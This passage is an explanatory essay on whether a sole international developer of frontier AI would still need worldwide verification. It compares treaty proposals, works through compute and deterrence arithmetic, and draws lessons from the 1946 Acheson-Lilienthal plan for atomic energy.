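# Whether an exclusive international AI developer still needs worldwide verification

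## What an exclusive international AI developer would be

An exclusive international AI developer, or sole developer, is a proposed treaty body that would be the only organization in the world legally allowed to build the most capable AI. Governments would run it jointly and forbid their companies, universities and own agencies from training competing systems. Supporters hope it would end the race between companies and between states, since a developer without rivals could pause to test its systems without falling behind. The idea has a precedent in the 1946 plans to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority. A more modest alternative is a verifier-only body, which would check that everyone keeps to agreed limits on AI but would build none itself.

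A verifier-only body relies on verification, meaning methods that let one party check whether another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. A sole developer might need less verification, because it has no lawful competitors to inspect and knows what its own machines are doing. Whether it could manage with less depends on what it would forbid and what the forbidden activity consists of.

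### How a frontier system is trained

Engineers build a system like ChatGPT by setting up a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, and using computers to find good values for them. In the first and usually longest stage, the computer takes a passage of text, predicts the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later stages, called post-training, train the model on questions, programming tasks and conversation. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies it has the system without paying to develop it.

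All this costs arithmetic. One operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, is a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the total FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for every fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

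or a six with 24 zeros after it. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for AI, performs at best about 10^15 such operations a second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate a single H100 would need some 475 years. Five thousand of them would finish in five weeks, provided that fast connections join them, because the chips must keep exchanging their corrections to the weights. Frontier training, meaning training at or near the highest capability yet reached, is for this reason an industrial activity, with thousands of specialised chips and the buildings and power supply to match.

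Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, where a chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. Nobody can measure how capable a system will be before it exists, so most proposals instead set a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which a run needs permission or is illegal.

### Three proposals for a sole developer

The proposal closest to a pure monopoly is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.) The paper describes a highly secure facility that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". A global moratorium would ban everyone else from training runs above a compute threshold. The suggested threshold is 10^24 FLOP. A footnote outlines a version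 with two thresholds, in which national authorities audit runs above the lower one and the ban applies only above the higher one. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would continue as before.

The consortium's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and look for designs with provable limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. Member states would share the benefits.

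Hausenloy and his co-authors object that some governance proposals rely on examining a finished system, which is too late if dangerous abilities can appear during training. They argue that supervision must start earlier, be constant and include the power to abort a run, and they conclude that development has to move to a single central site and be banned everywhere else. Their argument supports supervision during training more strongly than it supports a single site, because inspectors could also monitor training in data centres run by others. A rival proposal from 2025 would put them there.

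To enforce the moratorium, member states would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse oversized runs, and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, and they accept that it may require physical access to data centres. To make the ban last, they add a directory of chips, and export controls against states that stay out or do not comply. They "do not address the political feasibility of implementing a moratorium", nor the rules that would enforce one. A short paper may limit itself in this way, but exclusivity depends on the part they omit. In their conclusion they also allow that an auditing mechanism similar to the IAEA could complement MAGIC, so they do not present the sole developer as a substitute for the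 inspector.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan in three phases. Phase 0 would use national laws and institutions to keep anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for twenty years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national measures. Phase 2 turns to the science of building powerful AI under human control. The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. One commenter on the web forum LessWrong saw the plan's core as a Manhattan Project for intelligence with more attention to international stability and "a ban on competitors". Another thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not stop people from improving the algorithms. Because prohibition comes first, the plan needs working enforcement before any international arrangement exists to support it.

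The third proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who presents it as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to pursue. He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. He models it on Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, and large companies could also buy in, but the companies would get no vote.

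Votes would be allocated according to investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders a combined 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that respect the project's limits, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the AI, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Kill switches and divided weights would help guard against seizure by one member.

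In MacAskill's summary, members "agree to ban all frontier training runs outside of the project", but the draft treaty at the end of the same note lets a member train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and the member accepts oversight. The oversight is meant to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. Under this licensing system, somebody must judge what a licensed model is learning to do, which would not be necessary under an outright ban. The threshold is also a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC. At the rate assumed earlier, 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months, so a very large run could still need no permission.

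### An agreement that only checks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that nobody develop frontier AI. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They think no company, regulator or international body knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that a joint project wouldn't either. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. People could still use existing AI.

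The agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate ceiling of 10^23 for post-training. These limits are low, since about thirty models had already passed 10^25 by 2025. The parties must also move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. A cluster of about that size cost $500,000 or so in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Sixteen H100s running continuously at the rate used above would take roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the clusters left outside monitored facilities could train only slowly unless somebody secretly pooled them.

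Fixed compute thresholds become less effective over time because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^22 three years later. The MAGIC proposal therefore lowers the threshold over time. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research, including work on cheaper training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading one training run over many sites.

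A Coalition Technical Body would do most of the checking, under an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China and decide unanimously. The technical body would help find existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and confirm what the chips in monitored facilities are doing. New chips are easier to follow because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A permitted run above 10^22 FLOP would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body could pause it. The United States and China would also keep watch through their own intelligence services. Any party could ask for an inspection at short notice, and interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban. Penalties would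 range from sanctions to, in an emergency, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the offending facility.

This design is closer to the sole developer than it looks. The MIRI draft by Scher and his co-authors lists the creation of a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so a verifier-only body might in time be replaced by a joint laboratory or work beside it. MAGIC and the MIRI draft differ on whether anybody should be building advanced AI yet, but both set the same threshold for outsiders, 10^24 FLOP.

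### Where things stand in late 2026

No sole developer exists, and neither does a body that only verifies and has powers like these. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers from countries including Norway, Germany, Kenya and Singapore asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain levels of capability. Their statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), did not ask for an institution that builds AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed it at publication.

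Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, appeared before the Security Council to ask for international safeguards and for assurance that no one company or country would end up with all the power of AI. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes a mixed reception. Britain and France supported common rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own technology and recommended open-source models, which others can download and adapt. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure". President Trump had rejected any international scheme the day before, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A monopoly on frontier training suits neither the United States nor China, the two states that would matter most to it.

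People who want stronger limits mostly ask for a ban and the means to verify it. Brakel urges governments to invest in verification hardware for a future agreement that includes both China and the United States (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, 2026). Legislators in the United States and Britain are considering bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament support the British bill, but the government told them that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

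Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and runs the non-profit ControlAI, now campaigns for something closer to MIRI's agreement than to MAGIC. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) calls for an international prohibition under a "trust but verify" regime, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who defies it. He repeated the call for a ban in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The treaty essay does not disown the 2023 consortium, but it does not propose a joint laboratory either. It leaves little room for one at the highest level of capability, because Miotti argues that no country has an interest in any actor, including itself, building superintelligence.

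One argument for leaving out the laboratory applies to all three sole-developer proposals. A monopoly on frontier AI holds only if somebody finds the breaches, so a sole developer needs everything a verifier-only body needs and must also build AI.

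## Why a monopoly on frontier AI depends on detecting breaches

A treaty could make one body the only lawful developer of frontier AI, but the chips, the published methods and the people who understand them would still exist elsewhere. The argument that such a body needs worldwide verification has four premises:

1. A legal monopoly does not physically stop anyone else from training.
2. Some governments, companies or other groups would gain by breaking it.
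3. Enforcers can deter or stop them only by finding the breach in time.
4. Finding it means looking everywhere that frontier training could take place.

None of the four depends on whether the body that enforces the ban also builds AI. So if all four are true, a sole developer needs to inspect as widely as a body that only verifies.

### The ban and the temptation to break it

Governments could enforce the monopoly partly through physical controls on AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and lists measures that include kill switches, chips that run only with a valid licence, and a rule that AI chips must sit in monitored buildings. Authorities could even halt production, since so few factories can make the chips. But a licence check built into new chips would not restrict older chips sitting in warehouses. A sole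 developer could close that gap by collecting every AI chip in the world, but it would then have to verify that it had them all.

Whether anyone would be tempted to breach the monopoly depends partly on what they believe. An essay in Lawfare says that the winner of the race between the United States and China may gain unassailable military dominance, and that the loser may face annihilation if war breaks out. Miotti, by contrast, argues that no country has an interest in building superintelligence. If every government agreed with him, none would need to be deterred from building it. But deterrence would be needed if even one government disagreed, and a system well short of superintelligence could still be worth having. Supporters of a sole developer also can't easily deny that advanced AI is tempting, because they propose to build it themselves and share the benefits.

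### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a secret project is worth V to a government if it stays hidden, and costs that government C in penalties if inspectors find it. Let p be the chance that they find it. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p)V > pC,

so deterrence requires

p > V/(V + C).

These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has reliable figures for V or C. If the gain equals the penalty, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of finding the project. They need a chance above 91% if the gain is ten times the penalty, but only above 9% if the penalty is ten times the gain.

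The same reasoning applies to ordinary audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an organisation complies when its gain from breaking a rule is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting penalty and loss. The paper treats raising the chance of detection as more effective than raising the penalty. This is probably even more true of AI, because a penalty large enough to offset a military advantage may be one that nobody dares impose on a nuclear power.

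In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) considers two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances without being caught, and 1.0 if it is caught and both resume racing. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if detected. The formula above gives 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, which matches Gan's figure. He chose the scores to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from evidence.

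A 32 per cent chance of detection protects the agreement only if it deters everyone from starting a secret project, because a project that did start would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan gives a separate formula for keeping the chance of success below a chosen limit. A limit of 5 per cent requires about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, which at the costs he assumes is more than four times what either country would be willing to pay. This stricter standard is the relevant one for a monopoly meant to prevent even one dangerous system.

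The simple formula assumes that a government knows how good the inspectors are, cares only about average outcomes and will really suffer the penalty. A leader who thinks national survival is at stake may accept worse odds. The penalty may also never be imposed. In Gan's model, the penalty is that the other country resumes the race. When he substitutes the much higher risks of the scenario behind his model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart. For about the first six months of the pause, its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters a breach.

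The formula also omits the harm that a successful cheat does to everyone else, and the harm from false alarms, which punish governments that have kept the rules. Inspection creates security risks too. An article in War on the Rocks argues that every increase in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that efforts to limit the exposure leave doubts about compliance. Gan counts only resources as monitoring costs, so he may overestimate what countries would accept.

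### Several attempts, and the time each one needs

A chance of detection that looks high for one project looks worse for many. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 groups each try to train frontier AI in secret and that each has a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. To keep the combined risk down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to hold each group's chance of escape to about a quarter of 1 per cent.

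Twenty attempts may be too many to expect. If detection is 95 per cent likely, a group that weighs the odds will try only if success is worth more than 19 times the penalty, so most groups that try will be reckless, desperate or wrong about their chance of being caught. The attempts also may not be independent. One informer or one set of sales records could expose several projects at once, and a way of hiding that works for one project could work for all of them.

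Inspectors can also catch more by repeating their inspections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and notices 80 per cent of the faults in those it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and nearly 69 per cent over three. But three years may be too long to wait, and the auditor in this example has a complete list of the controls. Inspectors have no list of undeclared sites, and repeated visits to declared sites don't help find them.

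Detection therefore has to meet a condition on time as well as on probability:

time to detect + time to respond < time the hidden project needs.

Gan states this condition formally and exempts pauses due to end before the cheat could catch up. In his scenario, the weaker country would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader if it broke the agreement on the first day. If it broke the agreement a year later, it would need only 8.6 months, because it keeps acquiring computing power while it complies. An inspectorate that takes ten months to detect a breach would therefore be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. These times come from an assumed scenario, and the catch-up time against a sole developer that keeps advancing could be quite different.

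Responding to a breach can take up much of the time available. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain their agreement until month 18.9 if they respond at once, but only until month 14.8 if a response takes one month to arrange and month 10.9 if it takes two. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, before any response. Any diplomacy would also have to happen in the time available. A two-member council that must decide unanimously, as in the draft by Scher and his co-authors, could be slow to act against one of its members.

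### Where inspectors would have to look

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. This gives the enforcers the same three tasks as the technical body in the MIRI draft: watching monitored chips, following new ones and finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. As better methods reduce the computation a dangerous system needs, the sites inspectors must find become smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings. If the search fails, inspectors are watching only the chips their owners chose to declare.

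Verification can cover the whole world without inspectors searching every building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that governments obtain production and sales records from the main chip makers, compare them with the chips at declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. A shortfall would show that chips were missing, but not where they were. The fourth premise is therefore less demanding than it sounds, because inspectors have to account for all the chips that could do frontier training but need to search places mainly when the chips they count don't match the records.

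The accounting of chips must still be worldwide, because a thousand chips in an undeclared building can run the same computations whether the law permits frontier development by a treaty organisation, a group of licensed companies or nobody.

### What exclusivity does to the gain from cheating

A sole developer might, however, need less detection if it made cheating less attractive. Suppose that under a body that only verifies, the gain from cheating equals the penalty, so the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If a sole developer shared enough of its benefits to halve that gain, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Expulsion from the project would add to the penalty and lower the threshold further.

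Gan's results partly support this reasoning. When both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes less risky for them and cheating becomes less tempting. In his example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A joint laboratory that produced useful safety research, medicines or cheap computing for its members could have a similar effect if they expected the benefits to continue.

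A country that expects a smaller share of control over AI is harder to deter from cheating. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the control. If one expects only 45 per cent, it has less to lose by cheating, and on his figures the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32 to about 38 per cent. His model concerns two national programmes, not a joint one, but the same problem could arise among the members of a sole international developer. Under the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would hold most of the votes and China at best a minority stake.

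A monopoly may also increase the gain from cheating, because other states may fear the monopolist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* treats it as a serious possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI progress then accelerates sharply enough. A state that expected this, and doubted its influence over the project, could want a secret programme as insurance. The state would then be the monopolist's only rival, a far stronger position than being one developer among many. If this doubled the gain in the example above, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67 per cent to deter cheating.

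Giving one developer exclusive rights could make cheating more or less attractive, depending on the alternative and the cheater's motive. If an international body only verifies compliance and licenses several developers, a secret project adds one competitor to a crowded field and gains comparatively little. If the body enforces a complete halt, as Scher and colleagues propose, a successful cheat would have the only frontier system in the world. A government that wants dominance therefore has more to gain from cheating under a halt than under a sole developer, which would already have advanced AI. A government that mainly fears domination has more reason to cheat under a sole developer, because a halt leaves no monopolist to guard against. A designer who does not know which motive will prevail cannot count on an exclusive developer reducing the need for detection.

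The sums for several attempts and the condition on time are the same for both kinds of body.

### The charge that a signatory would simply cheat

Critics of AI treaties often say that a rival would sign and then keep developing AI in secret. The American National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) accuses China of consistently taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. This is mainly a claim about the penalty, C. If C is close to zero, the formula requires near-certain detection, and better inspectors cannot make up for governments that are unwilling to act on the inspectors' findings.

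Treaty drafters design for this distrust. Scher and colleagues assume that every party will want assurance that others are not running secret projects, and they give special weight to the ability of the United States and China to check each other by their own means. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, likewise argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

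An article in AI Frontiers describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The article responds to the objection that this would give away trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of them. If either country refused access or withdrew it, the other could fall back on export controls or sabotage.

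Whole-lab inspection deals with cheating inside known laboratories. A sole developer would already have taken frontier work away from those laboratories, so the best reply to the charge addresses the part of the problem that exclusivity reduces most. To find hidden projects, the article again relies on counting chips. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause together and audit each other's data centres, has the same weakness. Its designers think they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. But their notes on further work, *additional research for plan a*, say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

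### One organisation with both tasks

A proposal written for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gives both tasks to a single organisation. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) describes a treaty body under the United Nations that would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international programme to develop AGI, and oversee its use. The design is looser than MAGIC, since companies and universities would take part in the research and could sell certified products, but nobody could lawfully develop AGI without the organisation's approval.

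IAIGO's policing duties would be as extensive as those of a verifier-only body. It would keep a global register of high-performance computing hardware, using real-time data from cloud companies and the supply chain. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others once a year, and 30 per cent of all inspections would be unannounced. Serious violators would lose access to computing power and could face trade restrictions on AI hardware and criminal prosecution.

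Christoph sets targets of detecting 100 per cent of unauthorised AGI development and taking under an hour, on average, to detect serious violations. Meeting these targets would easily satisfy the conditions on deterrence and time. But an organisation cannot count the projects it has missed, so nobody could confirm that it had reached the first target. The same list includes a target of only 90 per cent participation by eligible nations.

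The thresholds make the work harder still because they cover training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP), less than a tenth of the limit suggested for MAGIC. A thousand H100s, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would complete such a run in two and a half days. One run would hardly produce a rival AGI, but it could begin and end between two quarterly inspections. Timely detection would therefore depend on the real-time data, which deliberately unregistered hardware does not supply.

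Christoph admits that AGI developers could move between cloud providers or spread their work over distributed networks, and that major powers may expect to gain more by acting alone. To encourage these powers to participate, the proposal offers them leadership posts and preferential access to research facilities. The United States and China might jointly lead the verification programme. Each could then monitor the other, but the two states most capable of running a hidden project would also learn where the checks were weakest.

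The developer and the inspector would also share a budget, because Christoph's Technology Development Fund would pay for tracking computing power worldwide as well as for safety research and technical infrastructure. Any increase in the cost of finding hidden chips would leave less money for making the organisation's own AI safe.

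## The 1946 argument that international ownership makes inspection easier

Long before Christoph, the first people to propose that one body both develop and inspect a dangerous technology expected combining the roles to make inspection much easier. In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, chaired the committee's five consultants. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

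*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), best known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run, on behalf of all nations, the activities that led towards a bomb. The report contains the strongest historical argument against the view that a sole developer must inspect as widely as a body that only verifies.

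### Why inspection alone seemed hopeless

The consultants had set out to design an inspection system. Most people then had in mind a scheme in which countries would renounce atomic weapons, keep their atomic industries and admit international inspectors. But a weapons programme and a power programme share most of their steps. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind usable in a bomb, so a bomb-maker must either separate it in an enormous plant or use uranium in a reactor to produce plutonium. Both materials can also fuel power stations. An inspector would see the same machines whether or not the owner was honest, and would have to establish that nobody was taking material away.

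Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one type of separation plant, would need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also thought that inspection would fail because of national rivalry, however skilled the inspectors were, since a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme.

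The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the unanimous conclusion that a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspection offered no prospect of security. It still regarded inspection as a vital part of any system of safeguards, and it looked for other measures that would give inspectors less to do and make their remaining work simpler.

### Possession as the breach

The first reason *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives for international ownership is that inspectors could spot an operation "that should not be going on at all" much more easily than they could catch a lawful operation breaking the rules. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, finding a mine does not prove a violation, and inspectors must track where the ore goes. If only the international Authority may mine, opening any other mine is itself a violation, which the report calls a "red light". The same would apply to anyone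 else's plutonium-producing reactor, whatever its intended use. Interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be an equally clear warning.

A simple formula separates the two parts of the inspector's task. Let f be the chance that inspectors come across a forbidden operation, and r the chance that they recognise it as forbidden once they have seen it. The chance of detection is then

p = f × r.

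Suppose f is 40 per cent and r is 50 per cent, so that p, the chance of detection, is 20 per cent. Ownership could raise r to almost 100 per cent and so nearly double p. But p can never exceed f, so even perfect recognition would leave p at 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed to deter a cheat whose gain equals the penalty. Deterring that cheat would also require better searching.

The consultants believed that ownership would help with the search too. As they argue in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's own surveys would teach it more about the world's uranium than any inspection force could know. They admitted that camouflage or a remote location could make a single illegal operation much harder to find. But a secret weapons programme would need a whole series of operations, from the mine to the bomb, and they thought that an effort large enough to be a threat "should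 be impossible to hide". If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each of five steps, for example, and these chances were independent, the probability of noticing at least one would be

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

The American public did not learn of the country's wartime atomic project until August 1945, despite the project's size. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) puts its cost at nearly $2 billion by June 1945, with 125,000 construction workers at the peak and a plutonium site of 600 square miles. The consultants' argument therefore depends on inspectors having a right to look, as well as on a programme being hard to hide.

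### Inspectors who also develop the technology

The second reason, according to Barnard and colleagues, is that inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. The separation plants of 1946 were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but no law of nature required this. If a government discovered a smaller and cheaper method, it could hide a plant from inspectors who were still looking for the old kind. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted the Authority to make such discoveries first, and they wanted it to study atomic explosives for the same reason.

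The Authority's scientists would also do some of the inspecting. When they visited a national laboratory, they could offer technical advice while checking its work, and the consultants expected such visits to be more effective than a formal inspection. The Authority could also make the sites it operated easy to audit. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that the Authority might leave some ore deposits unmined because they would be too difficult to audit, or choose one separation method over another because it was easier to control.

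This reason supports an inspectorate with good laboratories more clearly than a monopoly. An agency could study separation methods without owning all the separation plants, and the Soviet Union later proposed an inspectorate of this kind. The agency might not need ownership to influence designs either. Under "supervision", the UN Atomic Energy Commission describes a power to require owners to build plants in ways that hinder theft of material. Ownership would still give the agency's staff practical experience that visiting inspectors lack.

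The third reason is recruitment. The consultants expected able scientists to avoid a body that only audited, policed and looked for bad faith, and thought those who did join would not stay. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the motive for such work would be "pathetically inadequate" to an "immense and dreary task". They expected research and construction to attract better people, who would then be available to carry out inspections.

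The consultants offered little evidence for this prediction. The IAEA has since recruited inspectors without owning the world's reactors, though they may not be the inventive scientists the consultants had in mind. Even under international ownership, scientists who join to build things may prefer building to inspecting.

### A monopoly on part of the field

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides atomic work into "dangerous" activities, which only the Authority could carry out, and "safe" ones, which would stay open to nations and companies. The consultants proposed this division because they feared that a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back, to a lesser degree, the irritation, suspicion and deceit they expected from inspection.

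An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. This put uranium mines, separation plants, plutonium reactors and research on explosives in the Authority's hands. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Nations could also run small research reactors and, with some supervision, power stations.

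The power stations were the borderline case, and their safety depended on "denaturing". The Authority would mix the fuel with a substance that left it usable in a reactor but unsuitable for a bomb. A government that seized the fuel would have to shut down the reactor, clean the material of radioactive waste, remove the added substance in another complex plant and then build the weapons. The consultants estimated that making a small number of bombs this way might take two or three years. The delay mattered because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* requires any workable plan to give warning early enough for other countries to act.

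Possession was not a breach where the activity was classed as safe. An inspector at a licensed power station would still have to check that a lawful operation was not being misused, for instance that nobody had inserted fresh uranium to make plutonium. Treating possession itself as a warning sign reduced this work only where the monopoly applied.

The line between safe and dangerous activities rested on a technical forecast that proved too hopeful. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan* that the American negotiator told the UN within months that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. After 25 years, according to Wu, nobody had shown that it worked in practice. The consultants had warned that the line would move, and that no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining where the line lay. If the Authority had reclassified power stations as dangerous,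 it would have had to take them over or inspect them much more closely.

### The inspection that the plan still needed

In the consultants' plan, one of the Authority's main tasks would be to survey the world continuously for uranium and for thorium, another possible source of bomb material. Its geologists would need access to the countries where these might occur. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expresses a hope that this need would shrink as surveyors ruled out one area after another, but the Authority would keep the right to return to any region when new knowledge made this necessary. If it suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court, which might then ask the government to open the site.

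The consultants foresaw no systematic or large-scale inspection except of raw materials. According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, which had sponsored their work, worried that the draft played down the need for inspection. They were the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, which also counted against the consultants' view.

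The UN Atomic Energy Commission, in which twelve countries took part, worked out the search in more detail in its first report, of December 1946. The report treats the removal of material from known plants and the operation of secret plants as separate problems, and the case for international control is much stronger for removal from known plants. Measurements of the uranium entering and leaving a separation plant were too inaccurate to reveal a theft, so the Commission wanted the international agency to appoint the managers of such plants. It thought inspection was sufficient for declared mines and did not regard international ownership of them as mandatory.

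The Commission listed signs that would help reveal secret plants, including large buildings, heavy use of electricity and cooling water, radioactive waste and thick shielding. Governments would report on their geology, their larger mines and their stocks of specialised equipment such as gas centrifuges. The agency would compare these reports with air and ground surveys, and its inspectors would visit places that remained suspicious. They would also visit mines that produced other minerals, unless the geology ruled out uranium, because a gold or vanadium mine might yield it as a by-product. The inspectors would have unimpeded rights of entry and access in every member country.

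Some steps would be difficult to detect even with these powers. A secret refinery looked much like an ordinary chemical works, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission judged it "almost impossible" to detect the making of the bomb itself, which needed only a small workshop. The Commission concluded that the agency had to keep anyone from accumulating the fuel. Ownership helps the search because, if the agency runs the known plants well enough to prevent theft, a cheat must also build large, conspicuous plants in secret, though someone must still look for them.

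In its second report, in 1947, the Commission expected its plan for international ownership to need much less inspection than one that relied on inspection alone, as Wu notes. The same chapter still contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, six of them about secret activities. The agency could have visited any accessible place.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet proposals

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but preferred a vaguer "dominion" over the ore to outright ownership of the mines. He added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would enforce the treaty through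 its own laws.

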